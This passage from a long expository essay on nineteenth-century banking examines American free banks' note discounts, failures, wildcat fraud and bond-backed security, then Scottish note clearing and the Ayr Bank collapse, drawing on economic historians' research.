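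The list was more useful for comparing banks than for setting the overall level of note prices. Deacle and Economopoulos found that these prices didn't respond much to the value of the bonds, but varied systematically with each bank's risk and reputation. The gap between note prices and the value of the bonds behind them narrowed during the autumn, as the auditor sold the bonds of failed banks and holders learned what their notes would pay.

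### Where the theory fits badly

*Were U.S. State Banknotes Priced as Securities?* (Weber, 2005) tested whether notes were priced like bonds or shares, using quotes from New York, Philadelphia, Cincinnati and Cleveland. If they were, a note's price should have matched what its holder could expect to get for it after the costs of redemption. Weber called the evidence mixed. Notes traded higher while the issuing bank was paying coin, and prices generally reflected the costs of redemption, but the relationship was loose and some distant banks' notes traded at face value. In another version of the abstract, Weber concluded that the notes were not priced as securities.

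Crude quotes may be one cause. A Philadelphia reporter in March 1842 mostly used round figures such as 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percent. Rounding would hide a half-point difference in risk like the one in the worked example.

Many quotes also seem to have applied to a whole state. In March 1850, about 90 percent of the New York State banks outside New York City had the same Philadelphia discount, 0.75 percent, whatever their distance. This may not count much against the theory, because New York required its country banks to have an agent in Albany or New York City who would redeem their notes at a discount of 0.5 percent. A Philadelphia broker could therefore take the notes of all these banks to New York City, and the remaining 0.25 percent would pay for the trip.

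The reporters still listed three New York banks at a discount of 50 percent in 1850, which is harder to explain. The banks had failed six to nine years earlier, and Bodenhorn doubts that many of their notes were still around. If a researcher includes quotes like these, discounts will appear strongly linked to failure even if no broker predicted the failures. Removing the six largest discounts from the 110 New York quotes cuts the average discount from 2.49 percent to 0.72 percent.

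The note reporters listed prices but not how many notes changed hands at those prices. Bodenhorn's bank reports from March 1842 suggest that hardly any notes from some places did. Philadelphia's note reporters priced the notes of New York City banks, yet only two of the five Philadelphia banks in the sample held any, worth $450 in total. Brokers may have held more. Samuel Gorham, the Connecticut grocer, recorded the notes he bought but not what he paid for them.

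Most notes stayed within about 50 miles of the bank that issued them, and at that distance discounts were small. In Philadelphia, notes from banks 50 miles away had an average discount of 0.67 percent and a median of zero. For banks about 200 miles away, the average was 4.3 percent and the median was 2 percent. The studies by Gorton and Jaremski are therefore much better evidence about how brokers judged distant banks than about the notes most people carried.

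### Who was protected?

Historians and economists disagree about how hard this was for ordinary people. The historian Joshua Greenberg, who wrote a book on the period's paper money, argued in a 2020 talk that Americans had to "accumulate as much monetary information as they could" whenever they used a note. He thinks that as a result they knew more about banking than people do today, and that the pictures engraved on the notes helped a bank win their confidence.

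George Selgin of the Cato Institute thinks this makes everyday life sound much harder than it was. Merchants accepted "bankable" notes, meaning those their own bank would take, and generally refused the rest. Ordinary people could do the same or stick to notes from banks they knew. Selgin points out that until about fifty years ago, Americans did much the same with checks drawn on more than 20,000 banks. The engravings helped people tell whether a note was genuine, but a failing bank could also issue finely engraved notes.

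Bodenhorn's distances support Selgin here, since most of the notes a person came across would have been local. But copying the merchants only works if the merchants are honest. In 1815 a New York newspaper reported that a customer had paid a wood sawyer with a two-dollar note from a Schenectady bank. The sawyer's grocer refused to take it without a discount, although anyone in the city could exchange it for local notes at full value. The sawyer couldn't afford the loss and returned the note to the customer. The newspaper said that a grocer who read the price lists must have known better, but the sawyer had no list to show him.

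Selgin also calculates that by October 1863 someone who bought every bankable note in the country at face value and sold them all to a broker in New York or Chicago would have lost less than 1 percent. The figure deliberately excludes doubtful notes, and it dates from after the war had closed most of the free banks in Illinois. A note could also stop being bankable very suddenly. Notes of the Bank of East Tennessee passed normally in Tennessee early in 1856, but in December, after a run on the bank, New York brokers were discounting them by 75 percent. Selgin considers that bank untypical, and he is probably right, but the fact that most banks were better did not protect people holding its notes.

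A discount compensates the buyer of a banknote for future risk, but it doesn't help someone who already holds the note. Someone who bought Michigan Insurance Company notes in Philadelphia at 6 percent off and had to sell them in July 1845, when the discount was 25 percent, lost about a fifth of the money. A buyer that July made about 25 percent by selling in October, when the discount had returned to 6 percent.

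Discounts therefore protected brokers, as well as merchants who checked a banknote reporter before accepting an unfamiliar note. Both could refuse the note or pay less for it, and brokers could also spread their risk over many banks. Jaremski's conclusion that the market protected noteholders fits these two groups well.

People who lived near a bank took its notes at par, so they received no discount to offset a loss. They could hear a rumor and redeem their notes before anyone from Philadelphia, but that didn't help a worker who had just been paid in the notes and didn't hear it in time. Customers of Chicago's private banks were even worse off in 1861, because the bankers had read the lists and were giving customers the notes they didn't want to keep themselves.

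## How often did free banks fail, and who bore the losses?

Almost three in ten American free banks failed, meaning that they closed and paid their noteholders less than face value. Fraud caused some failures, most notoriously in Michigan, but far more followed a fall in the price of the bonds that free banks had to hold as security. Noteholders lost little or nothing in most years, but in Illinois in 1861 most of the free banks failed, and their noteholders lost about a third of their money.

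### Michigan's first free banks

Michigan's free banking law of March 1837 required founders to back their notes with mortgages on Michigan land or with personal bonds (written guarantees from local landowners). A mortgage counted at its appraised value, and the country was at the end of a land boom. Rockoff (1974), in *The Free Banking Era*, describes how someone could mortgage a worthless lot, get friends to certify that it was valuable, and exchange the mortgage for banknotes.

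In May 1837, before any of the free banks had opened, banks in New York and then Detroit stopped paying out coin. Michigan law required the Detroit banks to close, but in June the legislature suspended that rule, so new free banks could issue notes without having to redeem them. Dwyer counts nine banks in Michigan in January 1837, eighteen in December, forty in February 1838 and nine again by September 1839. These numbers are rough because founders registered with county officials, and the state's bank commissioners had to go out and look for the banks.

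A new bank needed coin equal to 30 percent of its authorized capital when it opened. The commissioners once found the same coins at three banks in succession. At the Jackson County Bank in 1838, a teller pointed out nine boxes under the counter that supposedly held $1,000 each, and opened one that was full of silver half-dollars. A commissioner picked a different box and found a layer of silver on top of lead and nails. The other seven were much the same, except that one had broken window glass under the silver.

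Nobody knows exactly how much Michigan's noteholders lost. The attorney general suggested in 1839 that about $2 million in free banks' notes was outstanding and that the banks were redeeming them at about 39 cents on the dollar. Dwyer roughly estimates the loss at $1.2 million, or 60 percent of the value of those notes. If the banks had issued the full $4 million they were authorized to issue, the loss would be 30 percent. Rockoff uses a figure of $1 million, about 11 percent of the state's annual income in 1840, but points out that many people had probably taken the notes at a heavy discount and so lost less.

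Dove, Pecquet and Thies (2014), in *The Michigan Free Bank Experience*, blame fraud for only about $350,000 of the losses and count perhaps a dozen true wildcats. The other free banks had lent out their notes, and if their borrowers had repaid, receivers could have used the money to pay the noteholders. But the state first delayed collecting these debts and then stopped in 1844, when its supreme court ruled the free banking law unconstitutional. The notes became legally worthless. If Dove and colleagues are right, the banks' borrowers kept much of what the noteholders lost.

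This correction is useful partly because one of the main witnesses was not neutral. Alpheus Felch, a bank commissioner whose recollections shaped later histories, had voted against the law as a legislator and was one of the judges who struck it down. But the correction doesn't make the law a good one. Felch also wrote that land was worth far less than its appraised value when the banks were closing, which is plausible after a land boom. Mortgages would then have been inadequate security even at an honest bank.

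Farmers were among the victims of the fraud. Dove and colleagues describe a bank president who, after the bank had closed, traveled the state buying horses, cattle and sheep with its notes. The president then sold the animals for coin or for better banks' notes, leaving the farmers with worthless notes.

### Counting the failures

Stories like these gave free banking its reputation. In *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (1983), Rolnick and Weber checked that reputation against state auditors' reports from four states. They chose New York because historians thought it had the soundest system and Minnesota because it had one of the worst. Wisconsin and Indiana had both good and bad periods.

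| State | Free banks | Closed by 1863 | Paid noteholders below par | Estimated losses | Loss per dollar of failed banks' notes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New York | 449 | 160 (36%) | 34 of 445 (8%) | $597,000 | 26¢ |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 79 (56%) | 37 of 140 (26%) | $503,000 | 24¢ |
| Indiana | 104 | 89 (86%) | 24 of 77 (31%) | $374,000 | 11¢ before 1856, 15¢ after |
| Minnesota | 16 | 11 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | $165,000 | 71¢ |
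| **Total** | **709** | **339 (48%)** | **104 of 678 (15%)** | **$1.6 million** | **about 22¢** |

The fourth column leaves out 31 banks because Rolnick and Weber couldn't find out what their noteholders received. If all 31 had failed, the overall failure rate would be 19 percent and the losses about $2.1 million.

Nearly half of the free banks closed, but most that closed paid their notes in full. Dwyer sees no more reason to worry about such closures than about grocery stores opening and closing. Free banks also lasted longer than the stories about them suggest, averaging 7.9 years in New York and 4.3 in Wisconsin, although only two in Indiana.

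The last column of the table covers only the notes of banks that failed. Rolnick and Weber also calculated what someone would have lost by picking a note at random from all those in circulation and holding it until 1863 or until its bank closed. In New York the loss was never more than one cent on the dollar. In Wisconsin it rose from nothing in 1853 to 12 cents in January 1861, and in Minnesota in early 1859 it was more than 50 cents.

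The New York figures start in November 1843, so they exclude the system's worst years. More than half of New York's estimated losses came from 15 banks that failed before October 1841. According to Dwyer's figures, holders of New York free banks' notes as a group lost 4 percent in 1842. After 1848 their losses never reached 0.1 percent a year, perhaps no more than people lost by misplacing notes or accidentally destroying them.

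### What the count leaves out

Rolnick and Weber count a bank as failed only if it closed and redeemed its notes below par. They chose this definition because the free banking laws were meant to provide a safe currency, not to protect depositors or shareholders. Depositors may well have lost money too, since most of these laws gave noteholders first claim on a failed bank's assets, but the auditors' reports don't show how much.

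The definition also doesn't account for delays in payment. Suppose a bank closed and the state paid its noteholders in full a year later. Rolnick and Weber would record no loss, but at 6 percent interest, a one-dollar note would have been worth about 94 cents on the day the bank closed.

Noteholders who couldn't wait for repayment often lost much more. In December 1854, New York brokers were discounting the notes of almost 90 percent of Indiana's free banks by 25 percent or more. Dwyer reports that holders who kept the notes of a typical failed Indiana bank eventually lost 12 percent, and none is known to have lost more than 20 percent. Someone who sold during the panic could therefore lose a quarter of a note's value even if the bank later paid it in full. Rolnick and Weber's total excludes this loss.

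Other errors overstate noteholders' losses. Rolnick and Weber based their estimates on each failed bank's last reported circulation, but the bank may have redeemed some of those notes at par before it closed. Noteholders could also sue the stockholders for losses the security didn't cover, and the auditors' records don't include money recovered that way.

The timing of a bank's collapse could shift losses onto people who had little choice about what money they accepted. In 1861, Wisconsin bankers decided to stop taking ten banks' notes at par, but they announced it only after some businesses had paid their workers in those notes, which led to a riot.

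Rockoff looked for a wider cost, reasoning that people who distrusted banknotes would hold less bank money and tie up more of their wealth in coin. In 1860, people in states that had experienced wildcat banking held about $6.55 less bank money each than expected from the states' wealth and urbanization. Rockoff estimates that this lowered income by about a dollar per person, using assumptions chosen to exaggerate the cost. The evidence is thin, because the comparison covers only 27 states and the $6.55 gap falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

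### How the bond deposit worked

Free banking laws after Michigan's mostly required banks to deposit government bonds instead of land, usually bonds of certain states or the federal government. In exchange, a state official signed a matching amount of banknotes and gave them to the bank. As long as the bank redeemed its notes, it collected the interest on the bonds.

If the bank refused to pay coin for even one note, the holder could make a formal complaint, called a protest. The bank then had a short time to pay. If it still didn't, the state closed it, sold the bonds, and divided the proceeds among all the noteholders in proportion to what they held. Any surplus went back to the bank's owners.

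Rockoff points out that when a bank was hard to reach, this equal division gave each noteholder a reason to let someone else make the trip and lodge the protest. An owner who didn't want to pay therefore had good reason to set up far from where the notes circulated.

The value of the deposit depended on the price of the bonds in it. If bonds backing $100 of notes fell to $70, the state would ask the owner to add $30 of bonds or hand back $30 of notes. Owners often had little of their own money at stake. Dwyer shows how a founder could start with $5,000, borrow the rest, use newly issued notes to buy more bonds, and collect interest on $50,000 of bonds. If the price of those bonds fell 10 percent, they would lose $5,000 in value, as much as the founder had put in. The owner might then prefer to let the bank close, and noteholders would bear any loss beyond the owner's stake unless someone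 could collect it from the owner.

Many states tried to prevent this by valuing bonds at their face value or their market price, whichever was lower. But this rule favored riskier bonds. A bank that paid $110 for a very safe bond with a face value of $100 got only $100 of notes for it, whereas a bank that bought a riskier bond for $90 got $90 of notes. The safer bond tied up $10 that the bank could have lent out. Dwyer suggests this may explain why banks in Illinois and Wisconsin held so many southern bonds when the Civil War began.

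### When opening a bad bank paid

Rockoff argues that wildcat banking was profitable when the law valued bonds at more than their market price. Suppose a founder buys a bond for $80 and the state lets it back $100 of notes. The founder spends all the notes, closes the bank and leaves town. The profit is:

*profit* = (*q* × 100) − 80

Here *q* is the price people pay for each dollar of notes. The founder makes $20 if they accept the notes at par and $10 if they accept them at 90 cents. The state then sells the bond and pays noteholders 80 cents on the dollar, so people who took the notes at 90 cents lose 10 cents per dollar of notes. The founder's gain equals the noteholders' loss, and it disappears if people will pay only 80 cents for the notes.

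The founder could also use the notes to repeat the scheme. If a bond seller accepted the first $100 of notes at par, the founder could buy bonds with a face value of $125 and collect another $125 of notes.

A founder could profit from a failed bank even if its bonds weren't overvalued, as long as the bank survived for a while. In another of Rockoff's examples, the founder pays $104 for bonds and issues $100 of notes. A year later the founder has collected $6 in interest, the bank fails, and the state sells the bonds, pays the noteholders and returns the $4 surplus. The founder has made $6 on an outlay of $4. Rockoff thinks something like this happened in New Jersey in the early 1850s, after the legislature began to accept Virginia's bonds.

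Minnesota is the clearest case of overvalued bonds. In 1858 the state let free banks back their notes with bonds that it was issuing to support railroads. The governor and the railroads fought in court over the terms, some newspapers threatened that the state wouldn't pay, and the bonds became almost worthless. The official in charge kept accepting them at 95 percent of face value, because marking them down might have looked as though Minnesota was repudiating its own debt. Rolnick and Weber's figure of 71 cents lost on each dollar of failed Minnesota banks' notes fits this account well. But Weber cites reasons to think that the banks issued the notes far below face value, which would make the true losses much smaller.

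The theory fits other states less well. Relying on one authority, Rockoff suspected that Indiana's auditor had valued bonds at par. According to Dwyer, later research found that officials everywhere used the lower of par and market value, except in New York from 1838 to 1840. Minnesota is hard to reconcile with such a broad claim, but the finding does weaken the case that Indiana's auditor used par.

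Rockoff's best comparison is between Michigan's two free banking laws. The second, passed in 1857, had much stricter rules on security, and there was no wildcat banking under it. Rockoff calls this strong evidence that the details of the law mattered more than conditions on the frontier. However, Rockoff's table of losses lists Michigan after 1857 among the states where little or no free banking took place, so the second law was hardly tested. A law could also be strict enough to deter banks from opening. Massachusetts passed one in 1851, and no bank opened under it until 1859.

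### Falling bond prices

A free bank could also fail without fraud. If its owner bought a bond for $100 and the price later fell to $80, noteholders would get the same 80 cents as in Rockoff's example. The two explanations differ over whether the bonds were already worth less than the notes when the bank issued the notes, so the dates of the failures help to choose between them.

Rolnick and Weber (1982), in *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures*, argue that most failures came from term structure risk. Long-term bonds lose value when interest rates rise, but banks had to redeem their notes at full value on demand. *Illinois Free Banking Experience* (Economopoulos, 1988) summarizes Rolnick and Weber's later test of this idea. They could date 96 of the 104 failures in their four states. Of those 96, 76 came during large falls in asset prices, 11 fit only the wildcat explanation, and nine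 fit neither.

A stablecoin backed by long-term bonds would carry the same risk. The GENIUS Act mostly avoids it by requiring short-term reserves. If interest rates rise from 6 to 7 percent, a 20-year bond loses about a tenth of its value, while a three-month Treasury bill loses about a quarter of 1 percent.

When bank failures coincide with a fall in bond prices, the banks' troubles may have come first. In May 1854, Ohio passed a law against using other states' small banknotes, effective October 1. Many Indiana notes circulated in Ohio, and people began sending them back for redemption. Indiana's own bonds made up about two-thirds of its banks' security, and their price fell by roughly 10 percent for two months from mid-August. Dwyer thinks the returning notes pushed down the bond price. If so, the banks' troubles started with the Ohio law, and the bond deposit made them worse because every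 bank in difficulty owned the same bonds.

The order of events is clearer in 1861. The prices of Southern states' bonds had begun to fall before the war, and the banks that held them failed after prices collapsed in April.

### What happened in Illinois

Illinois had 141 free banks, more than any state except New York, but Rolnick and Weber left it out of their four-state study. Economopoulos studied Illinois and found that only two of its free banks failed before 1861, with noteholders losing 8 cents on the dollar. From 1861 to 1863 another 89 failed, and noteholders lost 33 cents on the dollar. The total loss was about $3.5 million, more than twice Rolnick and Weber's estimate for all four of their states.

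Noteholders in Illinois lost millions of dollars, though Rolnick and Weber had doubted that losses in any one state were that large. Hugh McCulloch, who ran a bank that competed with Indiana's free banks, had blamed wildcat banking for millions of dollars in losses in Indiana and Illinois. He was right about the amount, at least if Illinois is included, but wildcat banking probably wasn't the cause.

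Economopoulos looked for three signs of a wildcat among the failed Illinois banks: a life of less than a year, a remote location, and bonds bought when the law let a bank issue more in notes than it had paid for the bonds. Of the 89 banks with enough information to classify, 52 showed none of the signs, 28 showed one, eight showed two, and one, the Farmers' Bank of New Canton, showed all three.

A remote location alone was a poor predictor of bank failure. The Bank of Southern Illinois was in Bolton, where only one family lived, yet it operated for more than five years before failing in 1861. About half of the failed banks were in places with more than 1,000 people.

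The third sign came from how Illinois law valued bonds. After February 1857, the state used a bond's average price over the previous six months, so the official value was too high after a sudden drop in the market. In April 1861 a founder could have bought Tennessee bonds and received notes worth 45 percent more than the bonds cost. None of the failed banks had opened in that period. This is evidence against the fraud explanation, as Economopoulos argues, but perhaps not very strong evidence, because the profit Rockoff describes depends on people accepting the notes at a good price, and few people in Illinois would have paid much for a new bank's notes that spring.

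The timing of the failures is more convincing. Tennessee bonds fell by 55 percent between June 1860 and June 1861. In November 1860 the state's bank commissioners asked 22 banks for more security, and as prices kept falling they had to ask all but 17. It isn't clear whether the banks closed because noteholders demanded coin or because officials demanded bonds. Economopoulos suggests that the official demands may have made matters worse by forcing owners either to put in more money while bond prices were falling or to let their banks close.

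Wisconsin's free banks jointly suspended coin payments in 1861, and 47 percent of them closed, compared with 87 percent in neighboring Illinois. Dwyer credits the suspension with much of the difference and thinks it cut noteholders' losses by about 20 percentage points.

Losses also varied with a bank's ownership. In later work on Illinois, Economopoulos found that banks owned by Chicago's private bankers generally closed without loss to noteholders, while losses at the other banks depended on which bonds they held. The Chicago bankers may have protected their own banks' notes even as they passed other banks' bad notes on to their customers.

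### Could a free bank have protected itself?

Of 872 free banks, almost 30 percent failed between 1837 and 1862. *Free Bank Failures* (Jaremski 2010) uses annual balance sheets from almost every bank of the period to estimate what made a free bank more likely to fail in a given year. Jaremski concludes that the underlying problem was the requirement to back notes with bonds, a risk every free bank shared, but that a bank could have avoided failure by making more ordinary loans and limiting the notes it issued.

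To see why this would help, suppose two banks each have $100 of notes outstanding and $100 of bonds on deposit. The first has no other assets, while the second also has $50 of sound loans to local merchants. If the bonds fall to $70, the first bank cannot cover the $30 shortfall, but the second can collect on its loans. The first bank might look just as strong on paper if it also listed $50 of loans, even if it had made them all to its own stockholders.

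The Cato Institute quotes a similar finding that falling bond prices were associated with failures of free banks but not of chartered banks. The prices that mattered were those of the bonds the law required free banks to buy. Chartered banks could back their notes with almost anything they owned, so they had no such shared weakness.

### Were chartered banks safer?

Weber (2006), in *New Evidence on State Banking Before the Civil War*, compiled a census of the country's state banks, partly to compare free banks with chartered ones. According to Weber's later paper on private money, 2,384 banks had existed by the end of 1860. Of these, 945 had closed, and at most 407, or about one in six of all the banks, had failed with losses to noteholders.

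Jaremski's failure rate for free banks is nearly twice as high, but it includes the collapse of 1861. Almost 30 percent of 872 free banks is about 255 failures. Subtracting the 89 in Illinois from 1861 onward and the 35 in Wisconsin in 1861 leaves roughly 130 by the end of 1860, or 15 percent of all free banks. If Weber's 407 failures include those 130, about 275 of the country's roughly 1,500 chartered banks had also failed, or 18 percent.

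Free banks may have been no more likely than chartered banks to fail before the war, but their chance of failing in any one year was probably higher. Most free banks opened in the 1850s, while some chartered banks dated from the 1780s. The two counts may also define failure a little differently.

When a chartered bank failed, its noteholders could lose more than a free bank's. In Maine, which never had a free banking law, holders of notes from nine failed banks recovered an average of 54 cents on the dollar, compared with 87 cents for 24 failed free banks in Indiana. Nine banks is a small sample, but it makes sense that a deposit of bonds, even bonds that had lost value, would be worth more to noteholders than a general claim on whatever a failed bank had left.

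Charters didn't prevent widespread failures either. Kentucky's legislature authorized 40 new banks in one act in January 1818. Weber found evidence that 15 opened. All 15 had closed by the end of 1819, and at least 13 of them had failed.

Over three-quarters of the 407 failures came in three periods: 1818 to 1821, 1838 to 1842, and 1854 to 1860. In each period, financial trouble followed or accompanied a big change in banking law, and many banks were new. In almost half of the years between 1810 and 1860, no more than one bank in 200 failed. Some states set up insurance funds for noteholders, but these often paid out long after a bank had failed.

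### Was forgery a bigger risk?

A note could also be worthless because the bank named on it had never issued it. Weber went through the New York City listings in a note reporter from January 1854 and found counterfeits recorded for 46 of the 58 banks. Counterfeits were also recorded for 14 of South Carolina's 19 banks, and every state had some. The reporter's advice on one Boston bank's notes was "better refuse all 5s".

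Weber thinks forgery flourished partly because so many different notes circulated over such a large area, and partly because banknote reporters came out only weekly or monthly, so new fakes had time to spread. Legal penalties were severe, with counterfeiters in Kentucky facing two to ten years in prison. But enforcement was local, and by some accounts the police often ignored the crime.

These listings don't show how many of the notes in circulation were fake. A single batch of fakes was enough to get a bank listed, and publishers left old entries in place in case somebody brought out a hidden stock of the notes. Rockoff compared two issues of the same banknote reporter and found that more than 90 percent of the banks listed as broken or fraudulent in December 1846 had already been on the list in November 1843.

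Even so, some arithmetic suggests that forgery was the greater everyday risk. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps $10 in notes on hand and takes in $300 of notes over a year. In a quiet year, one bank in 200 fails and its noteholders lose 28 cents on the dollar, the average among the failed New York banks in Weber's data. The shopkeeper's expected loss from failures is:

$10 × 0.005 × 0.28 = $0.014

That is less than a cent and a half a year. A forged note is worth nothing, and the shopkeeper risks accepting one with every sale. If only one dollar in 21,000 were forged, the expected loss from forgery would be just as large. The real proportion is unknown, but it was very likely higher, because forgeries of most banks' notes were in circulation. A shopkeeper who was fooled might pass the forgery on, in which case the loss fell on whoever finally got caught with it.

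The comparison reverses in a banking collapse. Illinois had 95 free banks in October 1860 and 17 in April 1862. A shopkeeper there who held $10 in notes from the failed banks lost about $3.30, even if every note was genuine.

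## How did Scotland and New England keep private notes at par?

In Scotland before 1845, and in New England from the 1820s through the 1850s, people could generally spend a distant bank's notes at full value. Banks in both places accepted one another's notes and regularly sent them back to the issuer for payment. This exchange, called clearing, spared the public most of the work of judging issuers and made it expensive for a bank to issue more notes than people wanted to hold. Clearing alone did not make a bank safe, but Scottish noteholders also had a claim on the personal fortunes of most banks' owners.

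### What happens when a bank issues too much

Suppose the public wants to hold $80,000 of bank A's notes, and A has issued exactly that much and keeps $8,000 in coin. A then lends another $10,000 in new notes. The borrowers spend them, but nobody wants to hold more of A's notes than before. Half of the extra notes reach A's own customers, who use them to repay loans, and the other half reach customers of bank B, who deposit them there.

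At the next exchange B presents $5,000 of A's notes, and A must hand over $5,000 in coin. A's circulation is back at $80,000, but its coin has fallen to $3,000, less than four cents for each dollar of notes. A also has $5,000 more in loans, which it can't quickly turn into coin. If it lends out another $5,000 in notes, it won't have enough coin to redeem them at the following exchange.

Without clearing, B might have paid A's notes out to its customers, and months could have passed before anyone took them to A for coin.

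In practice banks settle only the difference:

*payment by A* = *A's notes held by B* − *B's notes held by A*

Clearing restrains a bank that expands faster than its rivals, but it does much less when all the banks expand together. If A and B have each issued $10,000 too much, and half of each bank's excess has ended up at the other, each holds $5,000 of the other's notes and neither pays anything. The limit then has to come from people who redeem notes for coin, for instance to pay for imports.

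### From note duels to a note exchange

Scottish banks first returned each other's notes as a form of attack. The Bank of Scotland, founded in 1695, had no rival until the Royal Bank of Scotland opened in 1727. The economist Lawrence White writes in a chapter of *The Experience of Free Banking*, edited by Kevin Dowd (2023), that the Royal Bank's agents reportedly swapped its new notes for the older bank's and then presented those in bulk for coin. *The Last Word on Stablecoins and Free Banking*, an essay in defense of stablecoins, quotes the economist Randall Kroszner on the hired "note pickers" who collected the notes and took them to the Bank of Scotland all at once. Within three months, the Bank of Scotland had stopped paying coin for its notes.

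The suspension lasted eight months, but people kept accepting the notes at face value. The bank had promised 5 percent annual interest for the delay, as it had in two earlier suspensions. From 1730 it printed on its notes the option to pay a pound on demand or a pound and sixpence six months later.

The two banks made peace in 1751 and agreed to accept each other's notes. They then tried to drive out two new Glasgow banks, first by cutting off credit and then, by some accounts, with another note duel, but the Glasgow banks survived. In 1768 a bank in Aberdeen and one in Perth began accepting each other's notes, which made both banks' notes more useful to merchants trading between the two towns. The big Edinburgh banks began taking provincial notes in 1771, and from 1774 the exchange included every note-issuing bank in Scotland.

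A bank had a selfish reason to help its rivals in this way, because people were more willing to hold its notes if they could deposit them at any bank. Clearing probably shortened the time each note stayed in circulation, contrary to the stablecoin essay's claim that it kept notes in circulation longer. A bank that held a rival's notes could pay out its own instead and send the rival's back, so Scottish notes returned to their issuers quickly. The exchange still increased the total amount of notes that people wanted to hold.

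Quick returns also made forgery harder, since a teller at the issuing bank soon saw each note. The Bank of Scotland generally paid innocent members of the public who brought in forgeries of its notes. It refused to pay other banks for forgeries they had accepted, which gave their tellers a reason to check notes closely.

By 1845 Scotland had 19 note-issuing banks with 363 branches. It had one bank office for every 6,600 people, compared with one for every 16,000 in the United States, so a holder seldom had far to go to redeem a note. The banks' note exchange had no formal rules about capital or reserves. According to Kroszner, a bank had to pay what it owed each week, and the others could exclude it if they had doubts about it. Ordinary people could take membership as a sign that other bankers, who knew the business best, trusted the bank.

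### The Ayr Bank

In November 1769 a partnership called Douglas, Heron & Co. opened a bank in Ayr, in southwest Scotland. Its 136 original shareholders included dukes, lawyers, merchants and shopkeepers but no bankers, according to Electric Scotland's *History of Banking in Scotland*. Established banks had been lending less, and the newcomers thought them selfish. The Ayr Bank lent freely, including to its own partners. By 1772 it accounted for a quarter of the Scottish banknotes in circulation and 40 percent of all Scottish bank assets, as Rockoff (2009) reports in *Upon Daedalian Wings of Paper Money*.

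The Ayr Bank took part in the note exchange, and its notes came back almost as fast as it issued them. A more cautious bank would have lent less, but the Ayr Bank's directors borrowed in London to pay what they owed. They borrowed on bills of exchange, which are orders to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date, and paid off the bills that fell due with new ones, at a further commission each time. By the time the bank stopped paying in June 1772, it owed £220,000 on its notes, £300,000 to depositors and £600,000 on bills in London.

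Clearing had therefore limited the bank's notes without limiting its debts. It was as if bank A in the example had borrowed the $5,000 from a lender in another city after every exchange and carried on as before. An issuer can avoid the discipline of clearing as long as someone will lend it the money to settle.

The lending stopped when a London bank with close ties to the Ayr Bank failed. One of the London bank's partners, Alexander Fordyce, had bet heavily on a fall in the price of East India Company shares, lost, and fled to France. When the news reached Edinburgh, crowds soon gathered at the Ayr Bank's branch to demand coin, and the bank offered £100 to anyone who could identify the people spreading rumors about it. By June 25 it had stopped redeeming its notes.

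At least 13 private bankers in Edinburgh failed as well. Most of the note-issuing banks survived, partly because regular clearing had left them holding few of the Ayr Bank's notes. The Bank of Scotland and the Royal Bank had also expected the trouble and prepared for it.

Holders of the Ayr Bank's notes eventually got all their money, but some waited a long time. The bank redeemed nothing for about three months, though it promised 5 percent interest during the suspension. When it reopened in late September, it paid coin for notes only at Ayr, and the Edinburgh banks wouldn't take them, so the interest was little help to anyone in Edinburgh who needed to spend the notes that autumn. The Bank of Scotland and the Royal Bank agreed to accept the notes once the Ayr Bank gave up business, and they retired them in 1773 and 1774.

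The shareholders bore the bank's losses. By the end there were 241 of them, and together they lost about £663,000, or roughly £2,750 each. The total loss was about five times the capital that the bank had called up. The shareholders had to put land worth £750,000 up for sale.

Some of the loss came from the attempt to save the bank. To raise cash, it sold annuities on terms such as £100 a year for life in return for £700, a yearly payment of more than 14 percent. *The winding-up of the Ayr Bank, 1772–1827* (2014) names these annuities and the forced sale of assets as the main reasons the losses were so large. Selling everything took more than 40 years.

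People with no connection to the bank also suffered, because the crisis coincided with a recession and high unemployment. But the downturn was short. Rockoff finds that British bankruptcies peaked in 1773 and returned to their usual level in 1774.

### How much does Scotland prove?

White argues that the Scottish system was competitive and stable. An 1841 estimate put the public's losses from all Scottish bank failures up to then at £32,000, about half of what people had lost in London alone the previous year. From 1809 to 1830, an average of about 18 in every 1,000 English note-issuing banks failed each year, roughly twice the Scottish rate.

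White blames English law, which kept banks small until 1826 by barring those with more than six partners from issuing notes. People in the north of England often preferred Scottish notes. In 1826 residents of two northern counties petitioned Parliament to let them keep using these notes, and said that with one exception they had lost nothing on them in 50 years.

The failure rates are less convincing than the losses, because only seven Scottish banks failed in those 22 years. White's critic Larry Sechrest proposed adding earlier years, which makes the English and Scottish rates nearly identical. White replied in *Free Banking in Scotland* that the table covered only those years because the source for the English figures did. Noteholders cared more about getting their money than about whether the bank survived, and failed Scottish banks usually paid them in full.

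Other critics argue that Scotland relied on London. Cowen and Kroszner (1989), in *Scottish Banking before 1845*, call the Bank of England a "shadow" central bank for the Scottish system. Scottish banks settled with each other partly in bills payable in London, and they came to hold very little specie. At six provincial banks, specie fell from mostly 10 to 20 percent of what they owed on demand in the late eighteenth century to 0.5 to 3.2 percent in the early nineteenth. White thinks it fell because specie had become cheaper to get at short notice.

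The events of 1797 support the critics. When the Bank of England stopped paying gold that year, the leading Edinburgh banks illegally did the same. They feared that English demand would empty their vaults, and they couldn't get more gold from London. The Bank of England didn't resume paying gold until 1821. So for much of the period that White praises, Scottish notes were at par with Bank of England notes rather than with gold.

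White replies that each Scottish bank held its own specie and didn't rely on the Bank of England for reserves. Scottish banks also couldn't count on a rescue. The Bank of England offered the Ayr Bank £300,000, but on such harsh terms that the deal fell through. It was more generous to an Edinburgh firm, William Alexander and Sons, which got £160,000 in January 1773. The evidence shows that Scottish banks depended heavily on London's money market, but there is weaker evidence that the Bank of England supported them.

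Murray Rothbard adds in *The Mystery of Banking* that Scottish credit went through the same booms and busts as English credit. White thinks the Scottish ones were milder but calls the evidence only suggestive. Rothbard's point is a good one, and it fits how clearing works, since clearing does little to stop banks from expanding credit together.

The competition was also uneven. The Bank of Scotland, the Royal Bank and the British Linen Company had limited liability, so their shareholders could lose only what they had invested. Shareholders in every other bank were liable for all of its debts. Carr, Glied and Mathewson (1989), in *Unlimited Liability and Free Banking in Scotland*, argue that this difference protected the three from competition. All three survived while more than 50 other banks failed or left the business, and from 1800 they were on average almost ten times as large as the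 rest.

By 1845, however, the three privileged banks issued only about 30 percent of Scottish notes, and four of the six largest issuers had unlimited liability. Those six issued about two-thirds of the notes, so a few large banks did dominate, but none could dictate to the others. Agreements to fix interest rates in the 1830s and 1840s didn't last.

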